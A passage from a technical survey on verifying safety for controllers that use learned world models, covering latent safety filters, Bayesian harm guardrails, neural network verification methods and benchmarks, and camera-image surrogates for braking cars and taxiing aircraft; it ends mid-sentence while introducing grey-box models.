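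### Safety filters in learned latent spaces

Much of the recent work applies these methods to robots that act on camera images. An *encoder* network compresses each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and a learned dynamics model predicts the next latent state. A *safety filter* checks each action the robot's ordinary controller proposes. If the action seems to lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, the filter substitutes a backup action.

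*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates the main weakness of such filters with a simulated car. The training data never showed the car entering a forbidden area, and the model predicted that a car there would jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on this model will let the car drive into the area.

Their own filter, UNISafe, treats any transition with high epistemic uncertainty as a failure to avoid. It measures uncertainty by disagreement within an ensemble, after subtracting the noise the networks predict. They tested it from 1,000 random starts on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one.

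| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Same filter without separating out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Separating out noise mainly reduced the robot's needless caution. A 20% failure rate is a clear improvement but far from a safety guarantee. UNISafe sets its uncertainty threshold by conformal prediction, which guarantees a limit on how often the filter flags familiar transitions as unfamiliar. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the filter misses unfamiliar transitions, which is the more dangerous mistake. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter as a whole has no formal guarantee, and that the model can be wrong even in familiar situations.

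Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, come closer to a proof by bounding the model's error directly. A network predicts the shape of a set of likely errors for each latent state and action, and conformal prediction determines the set's size. The planner combines these sets into an approximate reachable set, and accepts only plans for which the reachable set stays close to the calibration data and inside a region that a learned classifier marks as safe. The classifier is also calibrated by conformal prediction, on images labelled safe or unsafe. In their tests, the method was safer than earlier ones. But the guarantee assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors, which may not hold because the planner chooses the actions. They try to make the assumption realistic by calibrating on varied, randomised runs.

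*When World Models Lie* (2026) uses a filter that adjusts its error sets to recent mistakes instead of relying on a fixed calibration set. The filter finds these mistakes by comparing each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation, and it judges each action by the worst case in the error set. Such a filter can respond to a change in the road, but only after some predictions have been wrong, which may be too late for a car with four seconds to stop.

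None of these filters can recover information that the encoder has discarded. If the encoder assigns the same latent state to a dry road and a wet one, the filter has to treat both alike, so it either blocks safe actions on the dry road or allows dangerous ones on the wet road. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much needless caution an encoder causes in a filter. The loss is also hard to detect from an ensemble, because the variation between wet and dry stops from the same latent state looks like noise. The networks can all predict the same noise, and UNISafe would subtract it.

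### Guarding against the worst plausible theory

A system can also keep many candidate models and plan for the most pessimistic of them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If every member predicts a low probability of harm from an action, the true probability must be low too. Averaging the members' predictions gives no such assurance, because the other members' low predictions may outweigh the correct member's high one.

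The committee can exclude theories that the data have made implausible. Each theory starts with a *prior* probability, and the data turn it into a *posterior* probability. The guardrail keeps every theory whose posterior is at least *α* times the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones. It blocks an action if any remaining theory predicts too high a probability of harm. (The *α* here is a cut-off and has nothing to do with the failure rate in conformal prediction.)

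The main theorem says that if *α* is less than *δ* times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm, however long it runs. The proof has four steps:

1. If the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of its posterior doesn't increase on average as data arrive.
2. So the probability that this reciprocal ever reaches 1/*δ* times its starting value is at most *δ*.
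3. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true theory's posterior therefore always stays above *δ* times its prior, and so above *α*.
4. The cut-off is *α* times a sum of at most 1, so the guardrail keeps the true theory, and the worst remaining prediction is at least as high as the true one.

The data don't have to be independent or exchangeable, so the controller may change as it learns. For independent data, the paper gives a simpler result that uses a single cautious theory, but it holds only after an unspecified number of observations.

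For the car, suppose there are three theories: it brakes at 5 m/s² (prior 90%), at 4 m/s² (9%), or at 1 m/s² because the road is slippery (1%). For *δ* = 5%, an *α* of 0.0004 is small enough whichever theory is true. At first the guardrail keeps all three theories, and it blocks the approach at 20 m/s because the car would crash if it braked at only 1 m/s². Then a brake test at low speed gives 4.9 m/s², with a standard error of 0.5, which practically rules out the slippery road. The car stops in time under both remaining theories, so the guardrail allows the approach.

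But the theorem requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior above zero. The road might be dry at the test site and icy just before the obstacle. None of the three theories describes such a road, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the brake test would strongly support the dry-road theory. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions of the data are closest to those of the true theory. Those theories can still be badly wrong about a rare kind of harm.

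Adding theories makes it more likely that one of them is true, but it also lowers their priors. The paper's experiment used a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if the reward is too high. The 1,024 theories were equally likely and always included the true one. For *δ* = 5%, the theorem requires *α* to be below about 0.00005. With a very small *α*, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With *α* close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories' predictions.

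Realistic theories of the world would be far more numerous and too large for exact calculation. The paper lists several open problems, including how to approximate the posterior with a neural network and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the resulting risk estimates.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a related proposal in which a network learns to approximate the posterior probability of statements in natural language, and a guardrail uses these probabilities to block harmful outputs. Its theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that systematically underestimates harm across many queries. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training, and the second is the largest factor by which training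 could increase that share. The paper argues that the first number should be small because these harms would take many coordinated errors, which are rare among untrained predictors, and that the second should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

This later theorem measures safety relative to the posterior instead of the true world, so it does not cover harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data. If the data contain no record of ice and the posterior therefore gives ice almost no weight, the predictor could approve the approach at 20 m/s and the car could crash on an icy road without contradicting the theorem.

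## Verifying a neural dynamics model directly

Suppose a team has trained a network to predict the braking car's next gap and speed, and has justified a bound on its one-step error. The team can then use the network itself as the world model and run a verifier on it. This doesn't require interpreting the weights, because a trained network is an exact mathematical function built from multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. A claim such as "for every starting speed between 19 and 21 m/s, the predicted gap stays above zero" is either true or false. Finding out which is difficult because an exact answer can take too long to compute, and a quick over-approximation can be too loose to prove the claim.

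### Bounding a network's output

The most common nonlinear step is the *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero: relu(*x*) = max(0, *x*). A tiny network with two such neurons is *y* = relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*). Its output is the absolute value of *x*, so if *x* is between −1 and 1, *y* is between 0 and 1.

*Interval propagation* works out a range for each neuron in turn:

1. *x* is in [−1, 1], so relu(*x*) is in [0, 1].
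2. −*x* is also in [−1, 1], so relu(−*x*) is in [0, 1].
3. The sum is therefore in [0, 2].

This range is sound but twice as wide as the true one. Reaching 2 would require *x* to be both 1 and −1, but computing the neurons' ranges separately ignores that they share an input. Splitting the input at zero fixes this. The second neuron is always zero from 0 to 1, and the first is always zero from −1 to 0, so each half gives [0, 1].

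*Linear bound propagation* tracks how each neuron depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, relu(*x*) is never above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and relu(−*x*) is never above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1 without any splitting. The lines *x*/2 and −*x*/2 lie on or below the two neurons' outputs and give *y* ≥ 0.

CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, starts at the output and substitutes such lines layer by layer until only the input is left. Shen and Chou explain that this often gives much tighter bounds than working forwards from the input, because it accounts for how later layers use each neuron.

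Linear bounds can still be loose. The network relu(*x* + 0.5) − 2relu(*x*) + relu(*x* − 0.5) has a bump of height 0.5 at *x* = 0 and is zero beyond ±0.5. The table shows the bounds each method gives for *x* between −1 and 1, with the best choice of lines.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2 | 2 |
| Linear bounds | −0.5 | 1 |
| Linear bounds after splitting at zero | 0 | 0.5 |
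| True range | 0 | 0.5 |

### Exact answers and their cost

*Branch and bound* automates the splitting. The verifier computes bounds for each part of the input region, discards the parts where the bounds prove the specification, and splits the rest further. It stops when no parts are left, when it finds an input that breaks the specification, or when it runs out of time.

A verifier can also split on a neuron instead of an input. In one case the neuron's input is positive and passes through unchanged, and in the other its output is zero. Once every neuron is fixed to one case, the network is linear and the verifier can calculate its exact range. But three layers of 64 neurons have 2¹⁹² combinations of cases, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Tight bounds let the verifier discard most of these combinations without examining them.

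*Mixed-integer encoding* hands the same choices to a general optimisation program. Suppose a neuron's input *z* is between *l* and *u*, where *l* is negative and *u* is positive. Its output *r* equals relu(*z*) exactly when some switch *s*, which is 0 or 1, satisfies these conditions:

- *r* ≥ 0 and *r* ≥ *z*
- *r* ≤ *us*
- *r* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − *s*)

Setting *s* = 1 forces *r* = *z*, and *s* = 0 forces *r* = 0. The program searches for the input and switch settings that come closest to breaking the specification. Linear bound propagation can supply the bounds *l* and *u*. A neuron whose input never changes sign needs no switch.

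Neither method is fast on every network. Guy Katz and his co-authors showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. A network can encode a logic puzzle, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron relu(1 − *A* − *B* − (1 − *C*)) outputs 1 if the clause "*A* or *B* or not *C*" is false and 0 if it is true. For an input *A* between 0 and 1, the expression relu(*A*) − relu(2*A* − 1) is zero only if *A* is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if the expressions for every clause and every input can all be zero at once.

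*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes 100 test networks based on this kind of encoding. The answers are known in advance, so the networks can also reveal bugs in verifiers. A network trained on braking data is unlikely to resemble a hard logic puzzle, but because of the theorem, we can't guarantee that verifying it will be quick.

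### Closing the loop

A proof about the car has to cover many steps. At each step, the controller computes an action from the state, and the dynamics network computes the next state from the state and action. The verifier does this for a whole set of states and uses the resulting set as the start of the next step, so any overestimate of the reachable states carries over.

For example, suppose a controller holds the car at 20 m/s by braking at *v* − 20 m/s², where a negative value means accelerating. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, the next speed is *v* − 0.1(*v* − 20), so any deviation from 20 m/s shrinks by 10% per step. If the starting speed is between 19 and 21 m/s, the next speed is between 19.1 and 20.9 m/s.

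A verifier that uses intervals first bounds the braking between −1 and 1 m/s², then the next speed between 18.9 and 21.1 m/s. The computed range of speeds grows by 10% at each step, when it should shrink by 10%. After 40 steps, or four seconds, it is about 90 m/s wide, while the true range is 0.03 m/s wide. Although every step is sound and the model is perfect, the computed range is too wide to be useful.

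Linear bounds avoid this by keeping the relation "braking equals *v* − 20" instead of the range from −1 to 1. Shen and Chou built their tool to keep such relations throughout, whereas similar earlier tools typically converted the set to intervals when passing it between the dynamics and the controller.

Putting a box around each set also loses precision. If one step rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. After two such steps the box's sides have doubled, although the true set hasn't grown.

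In *symbolic unrolling*, the verifier treats several steps as one deep network and bounds the final state directly in terms of the starting state, without intermediate boxes. For the cruising car, 40 steps combine into 20 + 0.9⁴⁰(*v* − 20), which gives the exact range. With neural networks the bounds are still approximate, and each extra step adds layers to analyse. Shen and Chou compared the two approaches over ten steps of a randomly initialised dynamics network. Bounding all the steps jointly gave slightly tighter sets, but their own step-by-step program was about 100 times faster.

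*Backward analysis* starts from the unsafe states and finds which earlier states could lead to them. With a braking rate of 5 m/s², the car hits the obstacle if *d* is at most *v*²/10, so a verifier only has to show that no starting state meets this condition. The verifier's bounds need to be tight only near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. CORA, a VNN-COMP tool, does something similar for single networks by repeatedly narrowing the region that could contain unsafe inputs.

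A verifier can also use a safety certificate instead of following the car over many steps. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains how a certificate replaces a condition on whole trajectories with one that a verifier can check state by state. The quantity *d* − *v*²/10 was the certificate in the first proof about the car. With a certificate, the verifier has to analyse only one step of a neural dynamics model, though for every state in a region, so looseness does not build up over many steps.

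VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of this type, in which a small ReLU network models a quadrotor's dynamics. The verifier has to prove a stability condition for the quadrotor's neural controller throughout a region of states. The combined network has six inputs and 275 parameters. The drawback is that somebody has to find a valid certificate first, often by training another network.

### Systems verified so far

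Most closed-loop verification still uses equations for the dynamics and a network only for the controller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison of tools for such systems. One of its 12 problems resembles the braking car. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car following another at about 30 m/s, and equations describe how both cars move. The car in front suddenly brakes, and the verifier has to show that the distance between them stays safe for five seconds.

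Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) also verified learned dynamics in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*. They trained networks on transitions generated from known equations, so they could compare the networks with the equations on the same task. A small neural controller had to follow a planned route past an obstacle, and the verifier unrolled all 100 steps at once. The table gives their results for simulated quadcopters, for which 100 steps is five seconds of flight.

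| Vehicle | State variables | Dynamics model | Parts of the starting set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar quadcopter | 6 | Equations | 4 | 123 s |
| Planar quadcopter | 6 | Network with three layers of 64 neurons | 25 | 60 s |
| 3D quadcopter | 12 | Equations | 4 | 2,153 s |

The learned model took half as long to verify as the equations it imitated, even with the starting set split into more parts. Verifying a simple wheeled vehicle likewise took 52 seconds with a network and 101 with equations. A neural dynamics model is therefore not necessarily harder to verify than an interpretable one. The number of state variables seems to matter more, since going from six to twelve made the computation about 17 times longer.

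The same work shows why simulation is a poor substitute for verification. In one scenario, a million simulated flights produced only seven collisions, while the reachable set overlapped the obstacle. The overlap alone could have been a false alarm, because the computed reachable set can be larger than the true one, but the seven collisions confirmed that the danger was real.

In one of Shen and Chou's tasks, a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block, and the learned model has five state variables and three layers of 96 neurons. On a real arm, the planner recalculated its route and reachable sets about ten times a second. Their largest test, a swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables, seems to use equations instead of a learned model. Their learned quadrotor model predicts only the three coordinates of position.

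They also measured how looseness grows over time. For the learned quadrotor model, the computed sets had about 1.3 times the volume of sets estimated by dense sampling, and 1.9 times when the horizon was five times as long. For a neural controller combined with continuous-time dynamics, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 18.6. The 18.6 figure excludes the 42% of runs in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%.

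To cover the real vehicle, a team has to add the model's one-step error at every step, which makes these sets even larger. Nath and colleagues' method already allows for a bounded disturbance at each step, and that disturbance could include the model's error.

### The size of network that verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is the main public test of how far verifiers scale. The winner in July 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the specification in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. One set of problems concerns networks with 300 neurons that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. When researchers first verified these networks, individual problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The time limit in 2026 was just under two minutes per problem.

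The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but parameter count is a poor guide to what a dynamics proof requires. The problems for that network involve small changes to particular images, sometimes to a single pixel, whereas a proof about a car has to cover a whole region of states and usually many steps.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the Python testing library Hypothesis, says he considers a model with a few billion parameters very small, but still much too large for verifiers to be useful. The network for pushing the T-shaped block has about 20,000 parameters, so a model with two billion would be 100,000 times as large. World models that generate video typically have billions of parameters, and nothing in the competition results suggests that anyone could verify one over many steps.

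Looseness can be a problem even for much smaller networks. Nath and colleagues analysed a planner with three layers of 256 neurons, and the reachable set they computed grew without limit, although the simulated trajectories stayed bounded.

They responded by keeping the large network out of the proof. A large planner proposes a route, a controller with 16 to 32 neurons follows it, and the verifier analyses only the controller and the dynamics model. In one test, the planner was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google that can interpret images. Following its routes without verification was safe in only 16% of 50 trials. By discarding every route it couldn't verify, the method found routes that were provably safe, relative to the dynamics model, from all the starting states in the test.

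This answers Hatfield-Dodds well when a few variables describe everything the specification mentions, as with a block on a table or a quadcopter near a known obstacle. It doesn't help if predicting harm requires a large model.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that verifiers often treat a computer's numbers as exact, and calls conclusions that rest on this assumption "completely irrelevant". In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. A network with large weights that nearly cancel can therefore produce a different output from the one exact arithmetic would give, and the output can depend on the order in which a processor adds the numbers.

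This is too strong for a small dynamics model, because the car never has to run it. The team can define the world model as the exact function its weights describe. Rounding then affects only the measurements of the model's error. Storing a deceleration of 5 m/s² as a 32-bit number changes it by less than a millionth, and even thousands of such errors are usually negligible compared with the car's tolerance of 1.67 m/s².

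The objection applies more strongly to the controller, which does run on the car's computer, and to the verifier, which calculates its bounds in floating-point arithmetic. A verifier can account for its own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and for the controller's rounding by widening each range. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP, say that their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. But Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic.

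The competition also changed its rules on rounding in 2026. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the input or output conditions slightly, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. The organisers now run every proposed counterexample through a fixed program and require its input to meet the input conditions exactly. If the output meets the output conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Cases extremely close to the boundary can still be judged either way. For the car, a team could avoid such cases by proving that the gap stays above 1 cm instead of above zero.

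Bugs may be a bigger risk than rounding. In the main track, the organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. They recorded none for Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems decided. Its developers created it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. However, a clean competition record shows only that the tests found no errors. The organisers eventually want to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

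## Verifying a controller against a neural simulator of its camera

In the proofs so far, the controller received the gap and the speed as numbers. Many cars have to estimate the gap from a camera image, so a proof about them needs a model of which images the camera can produce at each gap. Geometry can supply one for simple scenes such as a runway or lane markings. But an image of a stopped vehicle 30 m ahead also depends on the vehicle's colour, the sun, the road surface and the dirt on the lens. Nobody has an equation that covers all of these, so a learned component is hard to avoid, even for a team that uses equations for everything else.

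### A generator in place of the camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a *surrogate*, a stand-in that is easier to analyse than the original. The surrogate is a neural network that turns a state into an image. The example is a small aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera on its wing. The state is the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The controller estimates both from an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels, and a formula converts these estimates into a steering angle.

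The surrogate was a *conditional generative adversarial network* (cGAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces an image for a given state, and the other network learns to distinguish generated images from the training images, which were 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. The same state can produce different images, for example because the dashes of the centre line appear in different places, so the generator has two extra inputs, called *latents*, which take random values during training.

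Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs (two for the state and two latents) instead of 128 pixels. A verifier can then check the whole loop:

1. Divide the possible states into 16,384 cells, 128 along each axis.
2. For each cell, bound the steering angle over all states in the cell and all latents in a chosen range.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could be in one step later.
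4. Mark all cells off the runway as unsafe. Then mark every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked cell, and repeat until there are no more to mark.

The aircraft is safe if it starts in any cell that remains unmarked. Katz and colleagues proved that it stays on the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges with a reasonably small heading error. They also proved that it gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds if it starts within 10 degrees of the right heading.

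Both proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. One of the generators they trained produced only views between the dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered the dashes. To detect such omissions, they calculated how close the generator can get to each training image. This test can't detect views that are also missing from the training images, and they left other weather and times of day to future work.

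### Why small steps are hard to verify

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) applies the method to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car starts up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s and must stop before it reaches the vehicle. A network sets the brakes from the camera image 20 times a second. The generator takes the distance and four latents as input. A grid divides the states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

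Simulations found crashes from 3,463 cells. Most of these crashes are unavoidable, because the car needs 57 m to stop from 30 m/s even at full braking, which slows it by about 7.9 m/s². For the remaining cells, checking one step at a time proved nothing, not even that a car 60 m away and moving at 0.3 m/s would stop in time.

The grid causes this failure. In a twentieth of a second, that car moves at most 1.5 cm and slows down, but the verifier can't show that it has stopped. The car may now be just inside the next cell, so the verifier has to consider every state in that cell, including those where the car is 60 cm closer to the obstacle or still moving at 0.3 m/s. The computed set can therefore move forward a whole cell at each step until it reaches the obstacle.

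The remedy is to unroll several steps into one large network, so that the analysis returns to the grid less often. Cai and colleagues proved 384 cells safe with two steps and 2,669 with three, but 3,868 cells were still unresolved with three. Unrolling more than three steps made the analysis too slow.

When the controller made 10 decisions a second instead of 20, the car crashed from slightly more cells, but the unresolved share fell from 38.7% to 7.4%. At five decisions a second, it fell to 3.5%. The slower controllers are easier to verify but brake worse, so a team that compared controllers only by how many cells it could resolve would choose the wrong one.

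### Whether the generator should have random inputs

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue against using latents at all. A latent has no physical meaning, so nobody can say which values correspond to real conditions. To be safe, a team has to choose a wide range, and the verifier then has to consider many images that no camera would produce. The paper's generator has no latents and produces exactly one image for each state.

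The researchers trained the simulator to match the camera mainly in the parts of the image that affect the controller's action. They found these parts by covering small patches of each training image and checking how the action changed, then gave errors there more weight. They also penalised any difference between the controller's actions on the generated and real images.

On four simulated tasks, the cGAN's computed reachable sets were between 2 and 637 times as large as those of the new generator. For a braking car, the computed range for the safety margin was on average 1.8 m wide with the cGAN and 0.5 m with the new generator. Accuracy over a whole braking run improved much less. Simulated runs differed from the reference runs by 5.3% of the state range with the cGAN and 4.5% with the new generator.

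Removing the latents also changes what the proof covers. A camera 30 m from a vehicle produces different images at noon and at dusk, but this generator produces the same image for both. If the controller brakes correctly for the generated image but misses the vehicle against a low sun, the proof can succeed even though the car could crash. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may struggle with large changes in lighting.

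In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) agree that random latents have no meaning, but replace them with physical quantities. Their model for colour images of the braking scene has one latent, the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. They rendered 13,056 frames in a driving simulator and recorded the sun's altitude for each, so the network could learn how it affects the image. The network computes the scene's layout from the car's state, and the latent can only rescale and shift the values in each channel of the image.

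A proof with this model covers every altitude of the sun from the horizon to directly overhead. An engineer can dispute whether that is enough without understanding the network's weights, for instance by pointing out that it leaves out rain, fog and dirty lenses. A proof with the grayscale cGAN assumes that four numbers stay between −0.01 and 0.01, and nobody knows what weather that includes.

The verifier treats the sun's altitude at each step as independent of the last, so the proof also covers impossible sequences, such as the sun moving from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. This is sound, but it probably makes the bounds looser than necessary. Even so, physical latents seem the better choice for a safety proof, because leaving them out tightens the bounds mainly by ignoring variation that will occur in real camera images.

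### What full verification costs

Akinwande and colleagues combine several methods, starting with those that need the least computation. They first use simulation to search each cell for crashes. If they find none, they compute reachable sets forwards, split the cell where the bounds are too loose, and unroll several steps. Finally, they work backwards from the collision to show that the states the car might reach can't lead to one. The table compares their results with the earlier ones at 20 decisions a second. A GPU-hour is an hour of computing on one graphics processor.

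| Camera surrogate | Verified by | Proved safe | Crash found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale cGAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale cGAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The second row uses the same cGAN as the first, including its random latents. The latents may have increased the computation needed on this problem, but a better procedure was enough to complete the verification. The backward analysis proved 3,774 cells safe, and unrolling, the main idea of the earlier work, added only three more.

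The previously unresolved cells took about 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours, or about 16 minutes each. The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had already proved safe took less than 14 seconds each. This system has only two state variables. Adding a third, such as the slope of the road, and dividing it into 100 intervals would multiply the number of cells by 100. At the same average time per cell, the proof would take about 12 years on one GPU.

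The team has not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells for the colour images. They estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. Their model has about 29,000 parameters. The colour generator from the earlier work has 3.9 million, and its verification problem was too large for their processor's memory. Cai and colleagues had resolved about 92% of an easier version of the colour problem, in which the controller makes ten decisions a second.

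The smaller model also reproduced new frames more accurately. It scored 0.82 on a measure of structural similarity where identical images score 1, and the older generator scored 0.49. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because it was given the correct altitude of the sun for each frame, while the older generator's latents stayed at the middle of their range. The test frames also came from the same set of simulated drives as the new model's training data.

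The colour results depend on a further simplification. The original controller for colour images estimates distance with *attention layers*, which let every part of the image influence how the network processes every other part. They multiply quantities that all depend on the image, and verifiers can bound such products only loosely. Akinwande and colleagues used a convolutional network instead, which combines only neighbouring pixels at each layer, and measured what attention would have cost:

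| Network that estimates the distance | Parameters | Average error | Cells proved safe in about 10 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.38 m | 120 |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 0.38 m | 55 |
| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 0.17 m | 10 |

The most accurate network was the slowest to verify by a factor of 12. For a car that stops several metres short, losing 0.2 m of average accuracy to get a proof may be acceptable. But the proof depends on the largest error, and the networks could differ much more or much less in that than in average error.

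### From generated images to a real camera

Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces. They trained and tested it only on simulated frames, so such a guarantee would have to account for the differences between the generator and the simulator and between the simulator and a real camera.

The proof depends only on how the controller responds to the image. If a network estimates the gap from the image, a bound on the error of that estimate is enough, and the verifier doesn't need to model images. Bounding the largest error of a generated image directly looks hopeless, because a 32 by 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers and even a tiny difference in the wrong pixels might cause the controller to respond wrongly.

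Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, obtain such bounds from recorded runs using conformal prediction, which sets an error bound at a suitable rank among past errors. Perception errors are often larger in some states than in others, so they use a separate bound for each region of the state space:

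1. Divide the states into regions, and divide the permitted failure rate among them.
2. For each recorded run, find the largest perception error in each region.
3. Use these errors to calculate a conformal bound for each region.
4. Compute reachable sets with the equations of motion, allowing any perception error within the bound for the current region.

If the permitted failure rate is 5%, all the bounds hold throughout a new run with probability at least 95%, so the run stays inside the reachable sets with at least that probability.

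Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the regions. Suppose the braking car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s and starts to brake at 5 m/s² when its camera network first estimates the gap to be 50 m or less. It needs 40 m to stop. Suppose the network's error can reach 12 m when the obstacle is more than 80 m away, but only 4 m when it is closer. With a single bound of 12 m, the verifier has to allow for braking that starts at a gap of 38 m or less, and the proof fails. With separate bounds, the network must report 50 m or less by the time the true gap is 46 m. The car travels at most 1 m before its next decision, so it starts braking at least 45 m from the obstacle and stops at least 5 m short.

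They tested the method on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, using deliberately blurred images. With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% narrower in total than with the best version of an earlier method, whose bounds depend on time instead of state. The perception errors stayed within the regional bounds throughout 95.2% of 2,000 test runs, close to the target of 95%. The computation took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the earlier method, because the verifier has to follow several branches whenever a reachable set overlaps more than one region.

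If a team records the runs with a real camera, the bounds cover real images, including effects that no generator reproduces. But like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only if future runs happen under the same conditions as the recorded ones. Runs recorded in summer therefore don't support it in winter, when the sun is lower. A model with the sun's altitude as a latent variable covers both seasons, but only for generated images.

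Combining the two approaches would be a sensible next step. Geng, Li and colleagues suggest doing so by statistically bounding how far real runs deviate from runs with the generator, but they leave this to future work.

### Searching for failures with larger simulators

Generators too large for any verifier to analyse can still help test a controller, because searching for failures only requires running the simulator many times and looking for crashes. One such generator is GAIA-1, which the British company Wayve introduced in 2023 to generate driving videos. It has more than 9 billion parameters, about 300,000 times as many as the colour model above.

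A search for crashes also needs a less accurate model than a proof does. To prove that the car stops whatever the camera shows, the model has to include every real image that could mislead the controller. If it leaves out rain, the proof doesn't apply in rain. A search with the same model can still find a crash in low sun, and one realistic crash is enough to show that the controller needs work. The team can check the crash on a test track, so a false alarm wastes time but doesn't make the car less safe.

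In the braking benchmark, finding crashes took much less computation than proving safety, even with the same generator. Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each cell and found crashes from all but one of the 3,464 cells now known to be unsafe. Nearly all of the 1,043 GPU-hours in the later work went into proving that most of the other cells are safe. Before that work, it was unclear whether the 3,868 unresolved cells were safe or the simulations had missed crashes.

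Simulated failures are useful only if enough of them also occur in reality. Katz and colleagues found that their generator often produced images with visible flaws when its latents were near the ends of their range, so they narrowed the range. A crash caused by a flawed image may be weak evidence of how the controller would behave in reality. Akinwande and colleagues cite work by Ward and co-authors (2026) on two-armed robots as evidence that failures found in world models transfer to real systems. A proof would instead need evidence that every failure of the real system also appears in the model.

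A large simulator could also help find gaps in a small one. For each cell, the verifier computes a range of braking commands that should include the controller's command for every image in that cell. If a realistic frame from the large simulator makes the controller brake less than that range allows, the small simulator is missing that kind of image, and the team knows to add it to the training data.

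## Adding a learned correction to a physical model

No equation describes every image a camera can produce, but school physics describes most of what happens when a car brakes, and a grey-box model leaves only the rest to a network. Engineers call the process of building one *grey-box identification*, and the result has the form

*x*′ = *f*(*x*, *u*; *p*) + *r*(*x*, *u*)

Here *x* is the present state, *u* the action and *x*′ the next state. The function *f* contains the known equations, *p* stands for their adjustable parameters, and *r* is the learned correction. For the braking car, a team could proceed as follows:

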